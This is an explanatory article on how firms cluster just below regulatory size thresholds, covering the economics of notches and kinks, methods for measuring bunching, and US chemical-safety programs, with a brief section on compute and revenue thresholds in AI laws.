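# Bunching below regulatory thresholds by industrial operators and AI developers

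## What regulatory cutoffs are and why firms stop just below them

Many laws apply only to firms above a certain size. In the United States, a business with less than $500,000 in yearly gross revenue is exempt from record-keeping duties under the Fair Labor Standards Act, and one with ten employees or fewer doesn't have to keep certain logs of work injuries. The Federal Reserve scrutinizes banks more closely once they reach $250 billion in assets. In the European Union, an online platform takes on extra duties at 45 million monthly users. These examples come from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom. The group collected them because lawmakers had begun to put similar cutoffs into laws on artificial intelligence.

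A *threshold*, also called a "cutoff" or "line", is the number at which a legal duty starts to apply. The *running variable* is the quantity an authority compares with the threshold, such as revenue, number of employees, assets, or tons of a chemical. Economists also use "running variable" outside regulation, for instance for the test score that decides whether a student gets into a selective school.

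Some firms respond to a threshold by stopping just short of it. If enough do, a chart of firms by size shows a cluster just below the threshold and often a gap just above it. Economists call the cluster *bunching*, meaning that there are more firms just below the threshold than there would be without the rule. A firm in the cluster avoids the duty, and whether the public loses anything as a result depends largely on how the firm came in below the threshold.

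### Why regulators draw lines at all

The usual justification for cutoffs is that compliance has fixed costs. A $200,000 yearly audit takes 10 percent of revenue from a firm with $2 million in annual sales, but 0.1 percent from a firm with $200 million. Bradford's *Does Size Matter?* adds that the benefits of regulation generally grow with firm size, so a rule's costs can exceed its benefits for the smallest firms.

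Agencies also have few inspectors. Where a few large operations produce most of an industry's output, a size cutoff keeps most production under the rules while the agency deals with only a few operators (Sneeringer and Key 2010, *Effects of Clean Water Act Regulations on Firm-Level Decisions in Agriculture*).

A cutoff needs a measurable number, and hazard is hard to measure, so regulators use tons, employees or revenue instead. The fit is loose because most risks rise smoothly, and a plant with 101 tons of a solvent is barely more dangerous than a plant with 99. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* lists practical tests for choosing the quantity a threshold is based on, including whether a firm can know its number early and whether people agree on how to measure it. Those same properties make it easy for a firm to stay just below the cutoff. A plant manager who knows in January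 what the plant's tonnage will be in December can plan to finish the year below the limit.

Exempting small firms also has drawbacks. Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, observes that small firms may cause a disproportionate share of the harm, partly because they are exempt and partly because the exemption draws harmful activity towards them. Fines and lawsuits deter small firms less, since a firm with few assets cannot pay a large judgment. This weak deterrence is a standard argument for regulating firms before they cause harm, but the firms it applies to most strongly are often exempt.

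### Notches and kinks

How firms respond to a threshold depends on how it changes their costs. A *notch* is a threshold where a firm's total cost jumps as soon as the firm crosses it, while a *kink* changes only the cost of each additional unit beyond it.

*Buenas notches* (Slemrod, 2013) gives examples of both notches and kinks from US income tax. The Saver's Credit, a tax break for retirement saving, had a notch at an income of $30,000 for married couples. A couple with that income could claim back 50 percent of deposits of up to $2,000, but at $30,001 the rate fell to 20 percent, so one more dollar of income could cost them $600. An $8,000 credit for first-time home buyers also began with a notch in 2009, because a single buyer earning $75,000 could claim all of it and one earning slightly more could claim none. When Congress extended the credit in 2010, it replaced the notch with kinks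 by phasing the credit out gradually, so that each extra dollar of income removed a little of it.

Most regulatory thresholds are notches, because a firm that crosses one must meet the whole requirement, such as a permit, an audit or a safety plan. Some are also kinks, because the firm pays a lump sum on crossing and then a higher price for every further unit.

### One plant's decision

Suppose a safety duty costs $200,000 a year and applies to any plant that handles 100 tons or more of some chemical. Each plant has a size it would choose without the rule. Shrinking below that size loses the plant $1,000 a year times the square of the number of tons cut, so each additional ton cut loses more than the last. Plants count in whole tons, so the largest exempt size is 99 tons.

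A plant that would otherwise choose 100 tons can avoid the duty by cutting one ton, which costs $1,000 and saves $200,000. A plant that would choose 113 has to cut 14 tons, at a cost of 14² × $1,000, or $196,000. It still comes out $4,000 ahead, so it also makes the cut. A plant that would choose 114 would have to spend $225,000 cutting 15 tons to save $200,000, so it stays at 114 and pays for the duty.

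So every plant that would have chosen between 100 and 113 tons chooses 99 instead, leaving that range empty. Plants that would have chosen 114 tons or more still do, because in this example the duty costs the same however large the plant is.

In general a plant shrinks if its preferred size is less than 99 plus the square root of (compliance cost ÷ $1,000). The range therefore widens with the cost of the duty, though less than proportionately:

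| Yearly cost of the duty | Plants that shrink to 99 tons | Largest cut worth making |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | none | none |
| $50,000 | those that would choose 100 to 106 | 7 tons, costing $49,000 |
| $200,000 | those that would choose 100 to 113 | 14 tons, costing $196,000 |
| $800,000 | those that would choose 100 to 127 | 28 tons, costing $784,000 |

If the duty costs four times as much, plants up to twice as far above the cutoff will shrink to avoid it. Researchers can therefore use the amount of bunching to infer what a rule costs, as *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) describes for US securities law: a costly rule produces a lot of bunching, and a rule that costs nothing produces none. But they also need to know how much it costs firms to shrink, because a high cost of shrinking reduces bunching just as a low-cost rule does. If cutting tons cost four times as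 much in the example, only plants of up to 106 tons would shrink to avoid the $200,000 duty, the same as for the $50,000 duty in the table.

A kink at the same place would cause much less bunching. If a charge of $4,000 for each ton above 99 replaced the $200,000 duty, no plant would cut more than two tons, because the first ton costs $1,000 to cut, the second another $3,000 and the third another $5,000. Plants that would otherwise choose 100 or 101 tons would move to 99, and a plant that would otherwise choose 110 would move to 108. A few plants would bunch at 99 tons, with no gap above them.

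Real data are less tidy than the example. Kleven and Waseem (2013), in *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*, studied notches in Pakistan's income tax and looked for a surplus of taxpayers below each notch (the excess mass) and a shortfall above it (the missing mass). They found clear bunching, but also many wage earners just above a notch, where a slightly lower income would have left them better off. People cannot always adjust their hours precisely, and the same is true of plants and their tonnage.

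Still, the basic pattern does appear in industry. Under the US Clean Air Act, a factory normally counts as a major source, with heavier obligations, when its potential to emit reaches 100 tons a year. Potential to emit is the most a factory could release given its design and its enforceable permit limits. In the slides "Size-Based Environmental Regulation", Ozaltun, Shapiro and Walker (2025) use permit data to fit a model of how plants decide whether to be major sources. They estimate that the smallest plant willing to be one would have a potential to emit of about 124 tons a year, which corresponds to the 114 in the example. The model makes strong assumptions about how firms differ, so the exact figure is less certain than the bunching in the raw data.

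### Four ways of staying under a line

The plant in the example stayed exempt by becoming smaller. That is one of four routes, and often the most expensive.

A firm can stay below a cutoff by handling less of what is regulated. EHS Daily Advisor, a compliance-advice site, recommends that US plants close to the limit for accident-prevention plans re-engineer the process to use less of the chemical, or install a smaller tank. This is normally lawful, and a general duty to run a safe site usually still applies below the cutoff.

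A plant that drops from 113 tons to 99 to stay exempt is less hazardous than it would be with no rule, but it may well be more hazardous than if it had stayed at 113 and complied. If hazard is proportional to tonnage and the duty makes each ton more than about 12 percent safer, 113 regulated tons are less dangerous than 99 unregulated ones. Kaplow analyzes the general case and finds that the effect on social welfare can go either way. A firm that considers only its own costs may drop to the exempt size too seldom as well as too often.

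The missing tons may also reappear elsewhere. *Size-based regulation and water quality* (2025), a study of Iowa hog farms, examined 2003 US water rules that covered only the largest operations. It estimates that ammonia downstream of those farms fell by 6–8 percentage points. But many small and mid-sized operations entered the industry and stayed under the cutoff, and according to Ohio State University, where one of the researchers works, their growth offset the gain. The researchers could not distinguish the overall effect on water quality from zero, which does not prove that the rules had no effect.

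A firm can **split the activity** into pieces that are each below the threshold while keeping the total the same. Jerusalem's property tax once charged a higher rate per square metre on the whole of any flat larger than 120 square metres. Slemrod repeats a story, which he calls anecdotal, that some people bought two adjacent flats, each below the limit, and knocked down the wall between them.

Splitting an operation on paper does not reduce its hazard, but physical separation can. EHS Daily Advisor also recommends moving a tank far enough away that an accident in one process cannot set off the other. The law varies more on splitting than on any other way of staying below a threshold. Some statutes permit it because they have no rule against it, while others forbid it. A federal air-pollution rule in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, provides that dividing the ownership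 of an operation within one facility changes nothing unless control really changes hands. CustomsMobile's *§ 61.19* (1975), a copy of an older air rule, bans "the piecemeal carrying out of an operation" to avoid a standard that applies only above a certain size.

Firms can change how a quantity is counted while hardly changing the activity. A firm can send an invoice in January instead of December, or choose the more favourable of two permitted measurement methods. A factory classified by how much it could emit can lower that figure by accepting a permit limit on its operating hours, even if it never meant to run longer. Firms can also alter a product so that it falls under another definition. Slemrod recounts that when Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered back seats soon appeared on the market.

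Stopping just below a cutoff normally leaves the hazard unchanged. It is lawful as long as the rules leave the choice open and the firm truthfully describes what it did, but regulators prohibit some methods. For example, the air rule in the eCFR prohibits a plant from diluting its exhaust to meet a limit on a pollutant's concentration. If a plant did this, the instrument reading would be accurate, but just as much pollution would leave the chimney.

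**Misreporting** means that a firm is above the line but reports a number below it. This is normally illegal. The hazard does not fall, and it may grow, because inspectors and emergency crews plan around a false figure. Misreporting can produce bunching as sharp as that from honest adjustment. In earlier work on the US tax tables, Slemrod interpreted bunching inside very narrow income brackets as a symptom of evasion.

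A chart of reported sizes looks much the same however firms stayed below the threshold. Slemrod has proposed a ranking from tax research that helps a little in guessing which method they used. People change the timing of transactions most readily, followed by accounting and other forms of avoidance, and change real activity such as work and saving least readily. He concedes that nobody has explained the ranking satisfactorily. If it also applies to regulation, bunching below a yearly revenue threshold is more likely to come from firms shifting invoices to another year than from firms keeping their businesses smaller.

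### Training compute and revenue

AI laws mainly use two running variables. One is *training compute*, the total number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) distinguishes FLOP, which counts the calculations in a training run, from FLOPS, which measures how many a machine performs per second. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU AI Act, which is in force, and one of 10²⁶ in a US executive order that the government has since revoked. A cluster of chips that performs 10²⁰ operations a second would need about 28 hours at full speed to reach the EU threshold and nearly 12 days to reach the US one. Like tonnage, compute is a stand-in. Lawmakers use it because models trained with more compute tend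 to be more capable, and because a developer can estimate it before training starts.

The other running variable is the developer's annual revenue, which measures the company rather than the model. A revenue test can spare start-ups the fixed costs of compliance, the usual reason for exempting small firms. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* still urges caution about general measures of company size. It cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek as proof that small companies can build influential and potentially risky models, and notes that a very large company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI.

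## How bunching is measured

To show that too many plants report a size just below a threshold, such as 99 tons when the threshold is 100, a researcher has to compare the number that do with the number that would have done so without the threshold. The second number can't be observed, so the researcher has to estimate the *counterfactual distribution*, which is the spread of plants by size if the threshold didn't exist. Most disagreements about bunching studies are about how to estimate it.

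### From a histogram to an estimate

The researcher sorts firms into narrow bins, say one ton wide, and counts the firms in each. Bins near the threshold have gained or lost firms because of the rule, so the researcher leaves them out and fits a smooth curve, usually a polynomial, to the rest. The curve's path across the omitted bins is the counterfactual. As an equation:

Cⱼ = β₀ + β₁Zⱼ + β₂Zⱼ² + … + (a separate term for each omitted bin) + error

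Here Cⱼ is the number of firms in bin j, and Zⱼ is the bin's distance from the threshold. The equation includes a separate term for each omitted bin, so the counts in those bins don't affect the fitted curve. The counterfactual count, Ĉⱼ, is the value of the polynomial without those terms.

*Excess mass*, B, is the surplus in the omitted bins below the threshold:

B = Σ (Cⱼ − Ĉⱼ)

*Missing mass* is the corresponding shortfall, Σ (Ĉⱼ − Cⱼ), in the omitted bins above it. A surplus of 100 firms is large if each bin would normally hold 40 and trivial if each would hold 40,000, so researchers usually report a normalised figure:

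b = B / h₀

where h₀ is the counterfactual count per bin at the threshold.

Suppose the fitted curve for the plants that face a $200,000 duty at 100 tons is flat at 40 plants per one-ton bin. Some managers leave a safety margin instead of stopping at exactly 99 tons, so the surplus above the curve covers several bins.

| Bins | Plants expected | Plants observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 to 99 tons | 200 | 368 | 168 too many |
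| 100 to 113 tons | 560 | 392 | 168 too few |

So B is 168 and b is 168/40, or 4.2 tons, since each bin is one ton wide. Of the 560 plants that had a reason to shrink, 168 (30 percent) did. Chance is a poor explanation for a surplus this large. If plants chose their sizes independently, a count expected to be 200 would typically vary by only about 14.

Researchers also have to decide which bins to omit. They usually choose the lower end of the omitted range by eye, based on where the counts start to rise. At a notch, they often set the upper end by extending the range until the missing mass equals the excess mass. This assumes that every plant missing from above the threshold appears below it. If the rule made some plants close or stopped others from opening, the missing mass will be larger than the excess mass, and the procedure will put the upper end in the wrong place.

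### Kinks, notches and firms that stay put

Economists first treated bunching as a complication in their models of how people respond to taxes, according to Development Impact, a World Bank blog. Saez (2010), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, turned it into a way to measure those responses, using kinks in the US income tax.

At a kink, b equals the distance moved by the *marginal buncher*, the firm that moves furthest to reach the kink, provided that every firm responds and the counterfactual is flat. Under the charge of $4,000 for each ton above 99, the 80 plants that would have chosen 100 or 101 tons move to 99. Dividing 80 by the counterfactual 40 plants at each ton gives a b of two tons, which is also the most that any plant cuts.

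Saez's models convert this distance into an *elasticity*, the percentage by which reported income falls when the share a taxpayer keeps of each extra dollar falls by 1 percent. In a 1999 working paper, Saez explained that bunching in these models is proportional to the elasticity. In the tax returns, he found clear bunching at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a US subsidy for low earners, but only among the self-employed. A simple model of tax evasion can account for this bunching, so it may reflect how people report their incomes more than how much they work.

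Saez in effect drew a straight line across the omitted bins. Chetty and colleagues (2011), using Danish tax records, instead fitted a polynomial, the approach described above. Neither method distinguishes between firms hardly caring about the rule and firms caring a lot when few of them can adjust, because both cases can produce the same small cluster at a kink. The second case implies a much larger response once firms have had time to adapt.

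Notches help separate the two cases because they leave missing mass above the threshold as well as bunching below it. Kleven and Waseem's working paper on Pakistan's income tax, *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (2012), uses the range of incomes just above each notch where people would be better off earning slightly less. If everybody could adjust freely, this range would be empty, so the share of people who remain there measures how many are unable to adjust or unaware of the notch.

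About 90 percent of wage earners in that range stayed there, as did 50 to 80 percent of the self-employed. Kleven and Waseem concluded that, without these frictions, bunching would be ten times what they observed among wage earners and two to five times among the self-employed. People with experience filing tax returns were less likely to be in the range, which suggests that part of the friction was ignorance of the rules. If the same is true of firms, a new regulation will produce less bunching in its first years than later.

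The same correction works for the plants. If 30 percent of them respond at every size, each bin from 100 to 113 tons holds 28 plants instead of 40. Dividing the observed b of 4.2 tons by 0.3 gives 14 tons, the largest cut worth making. Given the example's assumed costs of shrinking, the duty must cost between $196,000 and $225,000 a year, a range that includes the true cost of $200,000. A researcher who took 4.2 tons as the largest cut would estimate the duty's cost at about $17,600, less than a tenth of the true cost.

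This correction is harder to make for regulation than for taxes. Pakistan's tax schedule sets the extra tax due above each notch, so anyone can calculate which incomes leave a person with less after tax than a slightly lower income would. With a safety duty, the researcher is usually trying to find out the cost of complying. The bins right next to the line are still informative, because a plant with 100 tons would knowingly stay there only if cutting one ton cost more than complying with the entire duty.

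Kleven and Waseem also compared taxable income with the wages that employers reported separately. They attributed about two-thirds of the wage earners' response to real changes in earnings and the rest to changes in reporting. A regulator could make a similar comparison for chemicals if it had an independent record, such as a supplier's delivery notes.

### A test for a jump at the line

*Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (McCrary 2007, final version 2008) provides a simpler test for researchers who only want to know whether firms are sorting themselves around a threshold. Regression discontinuity measures a programme's effect by comparing people just above and just below its cutoff, and it fails if people can choose their side. McCrary's example from employment law is a US anti-discrimination statute that covers firms with 15 or more employees.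 An owner who wants to avoid lawsuits might employ 14 people even when 15, 16 or 17 would be more profitable.

The test starts from a histogram with very narrow bins, none of which straddles the cutoff. The researcher then fits a line to the bins on each side separately, giving the most weight to those nearest the cutoff, and extends both lines to the cutoff itself. The test statistic compares the two heights:

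θ = ln(height just above) − ln(height just below)

If firms aren't sorting, θ should be close to zero. In the plant example, the average count per bin is 73.6 just below the line and 28 just above. With those averages in place of the fitted heights, θ is about −0.97, so a plant is 38 percent as likely to be just above the line as just below it.

McCrary tried the test on elections to the US House of Representatives and on House members' votes on bills. The vote shares of Democratic candidates between 1900 and 1990 showed no significant jump at the winning line, and no party can fine-tune the result of a popular election. The test found strong evidence of manipulation in the votes on bills, where members can bargain with one another and see how everyone voted. In simulations with no real jump, the test falsely detected one about 4 to 7 percent of the time, close to the intended 5 percent,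 even with only 1,000 observations.

The density test needs far weaker assumptions than the polynomial method. It assumes only that the counterfactual distribution has no jump at the cutoff, while the polynomial method assumes that the polynomial predicts the right counts across the whole omitted range. However, the density test does not estimate how far firms moved or what the rule costs them.

McCrary's density test can also miss sorting that happens in both directions at once. McCrary imagines teachers who mark some pupils down to make them attend summer school and mark an equal number up to spare them from it. The counts on each side don't change, so the test doesn't detect the sorting. Something similar could happen at a regulatory threshold if some firms shrank to avoid a duty while others grew to qualify for a licence that customers value.

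### Other things that look like bunching

Legal thresholds tend to be round numbers, and people like to report round numbers. Suppose half the plants with 98, 99, 101 or 102 tons report 100 even when no rule applies. If a law covered only plants above 100 tons, this rounding would put 240 plants instead of 200 in the bins from 96 to 100 and leave a shortfall of 40 just above them, which looks the same as bunching at a notch. If the law covered plants at or above 100 tons, rounding would hide real bunching, because it would move plants from the exempt side to the regulated side. One remedy is to measure the spikes at 80, 90, 110 and 120 tons, where no duty starts, and count only the part of the spike at 100 that exceeds them.

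Errors in the data blur a cluster. Kleven and Waseem argue that bunching studies need administrative records, because survey answers are often too inaccurate to show a cluster even where one exists. Firms also miss their targets, so the surplus spreads out and the researcher has to omit more bins. The width of the omitted range can change the estimate a lot. *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* (Blomquist, Newey and colleagues, 2020) repeated Saez's analysis of 1960s US tax returns with different omitted ranges. Leaving out incomes within $1,000 of the kink gave an elasticity of 0.088, and within $4,000 gave 0.390. Saez's preferred estimate was 0.170. Judging by eye, Blomquist and colleagues thought the kink might still affect incomes more than $2,000 away but not those more than $4,000 away, which favours the wider range and the higher estimate.

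Several laws may also use the same threshold. If requirements for a safety plan, insurance and reporting all start at 100 tons, the cluster reflects their combined cost, and the histogram can't show how much each contributes. To isolate the effect of one requirement, a researcher needs plants exempt from the others, or a year in which only that requirement changed.

Sometimes the cluster existed before the rule. Suppliers may sell a standard tank that holds 99 tons, or lawmakers may have set the line at 100 to exempt a group of existing plants. The density test would find a jump in either case, even though no plant had changed its capacity in response to the rule. Firms can't respond to a rule they haven't heard of, so if a rule takes effect on the day the government announces it and the cluster is already there, something else caused it.

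Bunching is also harder to measure when firms face the same threshold every year. A plant that limited its growth last year starts this year from a smaller size, so over time the rule can distort the distribution well away from the threshold, including the bins a researcher uses to fit the curve. Marx (2018), in *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data*, shows that this dependence between years can bias the standard estimate, as can firms entering or leaving the data because of the rule. In an application to charities, the standard methods overestimated bunching. Marx instead follows the same organisations from year to year and uses their past sizes to estimate where they would otherwise have been.

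### How much a cluster can reveal

Even a cluster that the rule certainly caused may not be enough to measure how strongly firms responded. The 80 plants that bunched at the $4,000-a-ton kink could include 80 from a single one-ton bin, 40 from each of two bins, or 20 from each of four, which would make the largest cut one, two or four tons respectively. To tell which happened, a researcher has to know how many plants each bin would have held without the rule, and this can't be observed directly because the plants have moved.

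Blomquist and colleagues argue that, in general, the amount of bunching provides one equation with two unknowns, the strength of the response and the counterfactual distribution in the range that people left. They prove that, for a tax kink, any elasticity above zero can reproduce the whole observed distribution of incomes, given a suitable distribution of preferences. In one of their examples, elasticities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 all generate the same data. They accept that a cluster at a kink rules out an elasticity of zero, as long as preferences vary smoothly across people. Bunching can therefore show that people respond to a rule without showing how strongly they respond.

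Saez, and Kleven in a 2016 review of the field, defend the method by pointing out that any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, so at a small kink the assumed shape hardly matters. Blomquist and colleagues call this circular, because the length of the stretch depends on how strongly people respond, and that is what the method is meant to estimate. They make the same objection to the polynomial, which fits the data closely outside the omitted range but is only an assumption inside it.

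The objection is logically correct, but its practical importance depends on how odd a distribution one is willing to believe in. Four tons would be the right answer at the kink only if the number of plants per bin halved exactly where the charge starts and then doubled again a few tons later. That pattern is possible, but it would need an explanation.

One reply is to state a modest assumption about the distribution and report a range. *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* (2022) suggests assuming that the counterfactual declines with size, which is natural where a threshold lies in the upper tail. This assumption often suits firms, since small ones usually outnumber large ones. Suppose that in the $200,000 example, the bins beside the omitted range held 44 plants on the lower side and 36 on the upper side, instead of 40 on both. If the counterfactual never rises across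 the omitted range, B must lie between 148 and 188, and b between 3.4 and 5.2 tons, which would be precise enough for most purposes.

Bounds computed from real data can be much wider. Blomquist and colleagues computed them for 1960s tax returns, assuming that the height of the preference distribution within the omitted range stayed between its heights at the two edges. The elasticity was between 0.036 and 0.144 with the narrowest range, and between 0 and 1.516 with the widest. Early studies of taxable income mostly found elasticities between one and three, and later ones found values between zero and one, so the widest range's bounds exclude none of the later results. The bounds are so wide partly because the number of taxpayers rose steeply around that kink, which made the heights at the two edges very different. A threshold on a flat part of the distribution would give tighter bounds.

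Conclusions drawn from bunching also depend on the economic model. In *Bunching at the Kink*, Einav, Finkelstein and Schrimpf studied older Americans whose drug insurance had a gap in coverage, so they paid a larger share of the cost once their yearly spending reached a certain point. Many stopped spending near that point. Several models reproduced this cluster but predicted very different spending under another insurance contract. The plant example avoids this difficulty only because it specifies how much shrinking costs.

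Blomquist and colleagues show that the size of the cluster is just as uninformative at notches. The width of the empty gap above a notch could solve this problem under a particular model of preferences, but they point out that real data rarely contain clean gaps. Kleven and Waseem's correction for people who don't respond to the notch can be used without a clean gap, though it too relies on a counterfactual.

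It is better to find the counterfactual in data than to extrapolate it. If the bins from 95 to 99 tons held 200 plants in the year before anyone proposed the rule, researchers can use that count instead of a fitted polynomial to estimate what the bins would hold without the rule. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2017), in the working-paper version of their critique, show that a change in the tax schedule can identify the elasticity with no restriction on the distribution of preferences, provided that the distribution stays the same. Data from after a rule's repeal can be equally useful. When Pakistan offered wage earners an alternative tax schedule in 2008 that in effect removed the notches, the clusters and the missing mass disappeared, which is strong evidence that the notches had caused them.

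Researchers can also compare firms under the rule with firms in a place without it. They then assume that the two groups are otherwise alike instead of assuming the shape of a curve. This is easier to check, because they can compare the groups at sizes far from the threshold. Comparing both places before and after the rule began is better still. If a recession shrank every plant in the year the rule began, a researcher looking only at the state with the rule would mistake some of that shrinkage for bunching. Plants in a neighbouring state without the rule would have shrunk too, which helps the researcher separate the effect of the recession from that of the rule.

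The rule change must, however, affect someone's choice. For taxes, Blomquist and Newey require that at least one person face different tax rates under the two schedules at the income they choose. For the plants, raising the threshold from 100 tons to 120 would be informative because plants in between would be free to grow, but adding a duty that applied only above 500 tons would not be informative about them.

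## Chemical stocks and chemical use kept below reporting limits

Two US programs try to prevent accidents at sites that hold dangerous chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs the Risk Management Program, which protects people living around a site. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces the Process Safety Management standard, which protects workers at the site. Each agency publishes a list of chemicals and their *threshold quantities*, the amounts in a single process at which the rules start to apply. The European Union's Seveso rules on major accidents also use listed quantities.

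A site above the EPA threshold must assess its hazards, work to prevent accidents and prepare for emergencies, with stricter requirements for riskier processes (The Texas Lawbook, *From West, Texas, To Washington, DC*, 2026). It must also file a risk management plan with EPA. The threshold applies to the amount held in one process at one time, so a plant can use a million pounds of a chemical in a year and stay exempt if it never holds more than the threshold quantity. Managers have a lot of control over the amount held because they can buy a smaller tank or order more often.

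### Ammonia in cold stores

Many cold stores and food plants use ammonia as a refrigerant. It cools well, but a leak can poison people nearby. The threshold quantity for ammonia is 10,000 pounds in both programs.

Suppose a cold store needs 10,400 pounds of ammonia in one refrigeration system. If the designer cuts that to 9,950 pounds, neither program covers the site, although the worst possible leak is only about 4 percent smaller.

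Some companies do run this close to the limit. In *Managing Risks Under Legal Thresholds*, a poster abstract for a process-safety conference, Desrosiers (2018) describes staying under the thresholds as common practice and says companies often stretch them "by fractions of a percent". On a 10,000-pound limit, half a percent is 50 pounds. He says other companies rely on an OSHA exemption for flammable liquids in storage tanks at atmospheric pressure, which changes what counts towards the limit but not how much they store. Desrosiers is a safety professional describing what he sees, and his account is good evidence that the practice exists. He gives no counts, so it can't show how many sites do it or whether ammonia systems in particular cluster just below 10,000 pounds.

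Manufacturers sell "low-charge" systems, which do the same cooling with much less ammonia, and advertise them partly as a way to stay below the threshold and avoid regulation. Whether a particular site is exempt depends on the total amount of ammonia in the process, including any older equipment connected to the new system.

Both programs count ammonia by process, so whether they cover a site depends partly on its layout. Vessels joined by pipes form one process, and so do separate vessels close enough for a single accident to involve both. Two unconnected systems with 6,000 pounds each, at opposite ends of a large site, are both exempt even though the site holds 12,000 pounds. If they stood side by side, they could count as one process and both programs would apply, so moving a tank further away can take a site below the threshold. This rule reflects the hazard reasonably well, because separation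 cuts the largest single release from 12,000 pounds to 6,000. But the site still has 12,000 pounds that could leak, and two systems to maintain.

Exempt sites still have legal duties. Under the *general duty clause* of the Clean Air Act, a site that holds any quantity of an extremely hazardous substance has to identify the hazards, operate safely and limit the damage from any release. OSHA enforces a separate general duty on employers. Desrosiers warns that the EPA or OSHA can hold a site liable for failing to control a risk it had identified. He adds that exempt sites can struggle to manage these risks without the programs' detailed requirements, and he suggests that they adopt the main ones anyway. The International Institute of Ammonia Refrigeration, an industry body, has written codes for systems below the threshold.

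This makes the notch at 10,000 pounds smaller than the full cost of the two programs, because a site that stays below it saves only what the programs would add to its safety spending. Careful operators who follow the industry code may save little more than the paperwork, but careless ones save much more. The firms with the strongest reason to stop at 9,950 pounds may therefore be the ones whose handling of ammonia most needs supervision.

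### Sites that left the Risk Management Program

A site already in the EPA program can leave it. According to EPA's *Updating RMP if substance no longer held in excess of threshold quantity*, a process is no longer covered once lower production or storage brings the amount of the substance below the threshold. The owner then has six months to update the risk management plan, or to deregister if the site has no other covered process. Owners who deregister are asked for the reason on the form.

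EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal to amend the program, quotes a count of the answers up to October 2016. The count comes from a public comment on an earlier version of the rules.

| Reason for deregistering | Sites | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No longer used any listed substance | 1,998 | 27% |
| Closed | 1,888 | 25% |
| Cut stocks below the threshold | 1,215 | 16% |
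| "Other" | 934 | 12% |
| Left the question blank | 1,470 | 20% |

The 1,215 figure counts sites that left the program, however far their stocks fell below the threshold. It would include a cold store that went from 10,400 pounds of ammonia to 9,950, and also one that went from 80,000 to 500. Some of these sites probably cut their stocks to escape the program, while others may have lost customers or found a cheaper process. The count also leaves out sites that have stayed below the threshold since they opened, which new sites can do more cheaply than old ones because they haven't yet bought the tank. Measuring bunching would require data on the actual stocks of sites on both sides of the threshold.

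EPA's proposal of February 2026 would add optional fields to the deregistration form, asking departing sites which safer technologies and alternatives they used. The form now collects little beyond the site's identity, the date and the reason for deregistering. The regulation's text would not change, and sites would still have to deregister within six months. EPA hopes to learn which changes made processes safer so that other sites can copy them. The answers could help with that, but they probably won't reveal much about bunching, because a fifth of departing sites left the existing question about their reason blank, and a company that merely cut its stock by 50 pounds would have no safer technology to report.

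The proposal isn't final, as far as the public record shows. The Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda lists it at the proposed-rule stage, and The New Lede's *As chemical accidents surge, watchdog warns of looming safety rollbacks*, published after a series of accidents in May 2026, still treats it as a plan. The 2024 rules are in force, though many of their major requirements don't take effect until 2027.

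Other parts of the proposal could affect bunching more than the form does. EPA estimates that withdrawing or loosening parts of the 2024 rules would save regulated sites at least $234.7 million a year. Bunching should decrease if the program becomes cheaper and increase under the full 2024 requirements. Researchers could use either change to estimate the response if someone records stocks both below and above the threshold. Operators may also respond slowly, because every administration since Obama's has amended the program, and a company may hesitate to redesign a plant around a cost that could soon change.

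### Toxic releases in Massachusetts

A third program, EPA's Toxics Release Inventory, sets thresholds for how much of a chemical a plant uses in a year. Congress created it in 1986, after an accident at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Plants publicly report how many pounds of each listed chemical they release, but only if they have ten or more full-time employees and exceed a limit for that chemical. The limit is 25,000 pounds a year if the plant manufactures or processes the chemical, and 10,000 pounds if it uses the chemical in any other way.

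Whether a plant must report a chemical depends on how much it uses, but the published figure is how much it releases. If a plant cuts its use of a cleaning solvent from 10,500 pounds to 9,900, it no longer has to report that solvent. Its published releases of the solvent then fall to zero, although it may be releasing almost as much as before.

In a paper for the EPA workshop proceedings *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004), Lori Bennear, then writing as Lori Snyder, measured how much this could distort the figures. The distortion mattered because some researchers took a 45 percent fall in reported releases across the country between 1988 and 1995 as a sign that making companies publish their pollution leads them to reduce it.

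The federal data don't show why a plant stops reporting. Massachusetts has its own version of the inventory, which also requires plants to report how much of each chemical they use. Its threshold is usually 10,000 pounds of total use, including manufacture, processing and other uses. When a plant stops reporting a chemical, it can explain why on the state's form, but it doesn't have to.

From 1990 to 1999, 1,092 Massachusetts plants filed 23,200 reports, each on one chemical in one year. In 3,758 cases a plant reported a chemical one year and not the next, and in 1,271 of those the plant gave a reason. In two-thirds of the cases with a reason (844), the plant said it was still using the chemical but its use had dropped below the threshold. Plants said they had substituted another chemical in only 87 cases, and had eliminated the chemical without a substitute in 60.

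Bennear filled in the missing answers using a statistical model fitted to the plants that had responded. The model predicted whether a plant had dropped below the threshold based on how far above it the plant had been, its releases, its industry and the year. Plants that had been closer to the threshold were more likely to have dropped below it and kept using the chemical. Bennear then applied the model to the plants that hadn't responded and estimated that 72 percent of them had done the same. Plants that responded and plants that didn't had similar average releases, but they differed somewhat in industry and in the years when they stopped reporting.

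Nobody knows what these plants released after they stopped reporting, so Bennear tried three assumptions. The first sets the missing releases to zero, as anyone who adds up the published figures implicitly does. The second keeps them at their last reported level. The third, which falls between the other two, assumes the releases shrank each year at the average rate among plants that kept reporting, about 5 percent for total releases and 20 percent for on-site releases. Total releases include waste shipped elsewhere for disposal or recycling.

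| Assumed releases after a plant drops below the threshold | Fall in total releases, 1991–99 | Fall in on-site releases, 1991–99 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 54% | 71% |
| Shrinking at the average rate | 36% | 65% |
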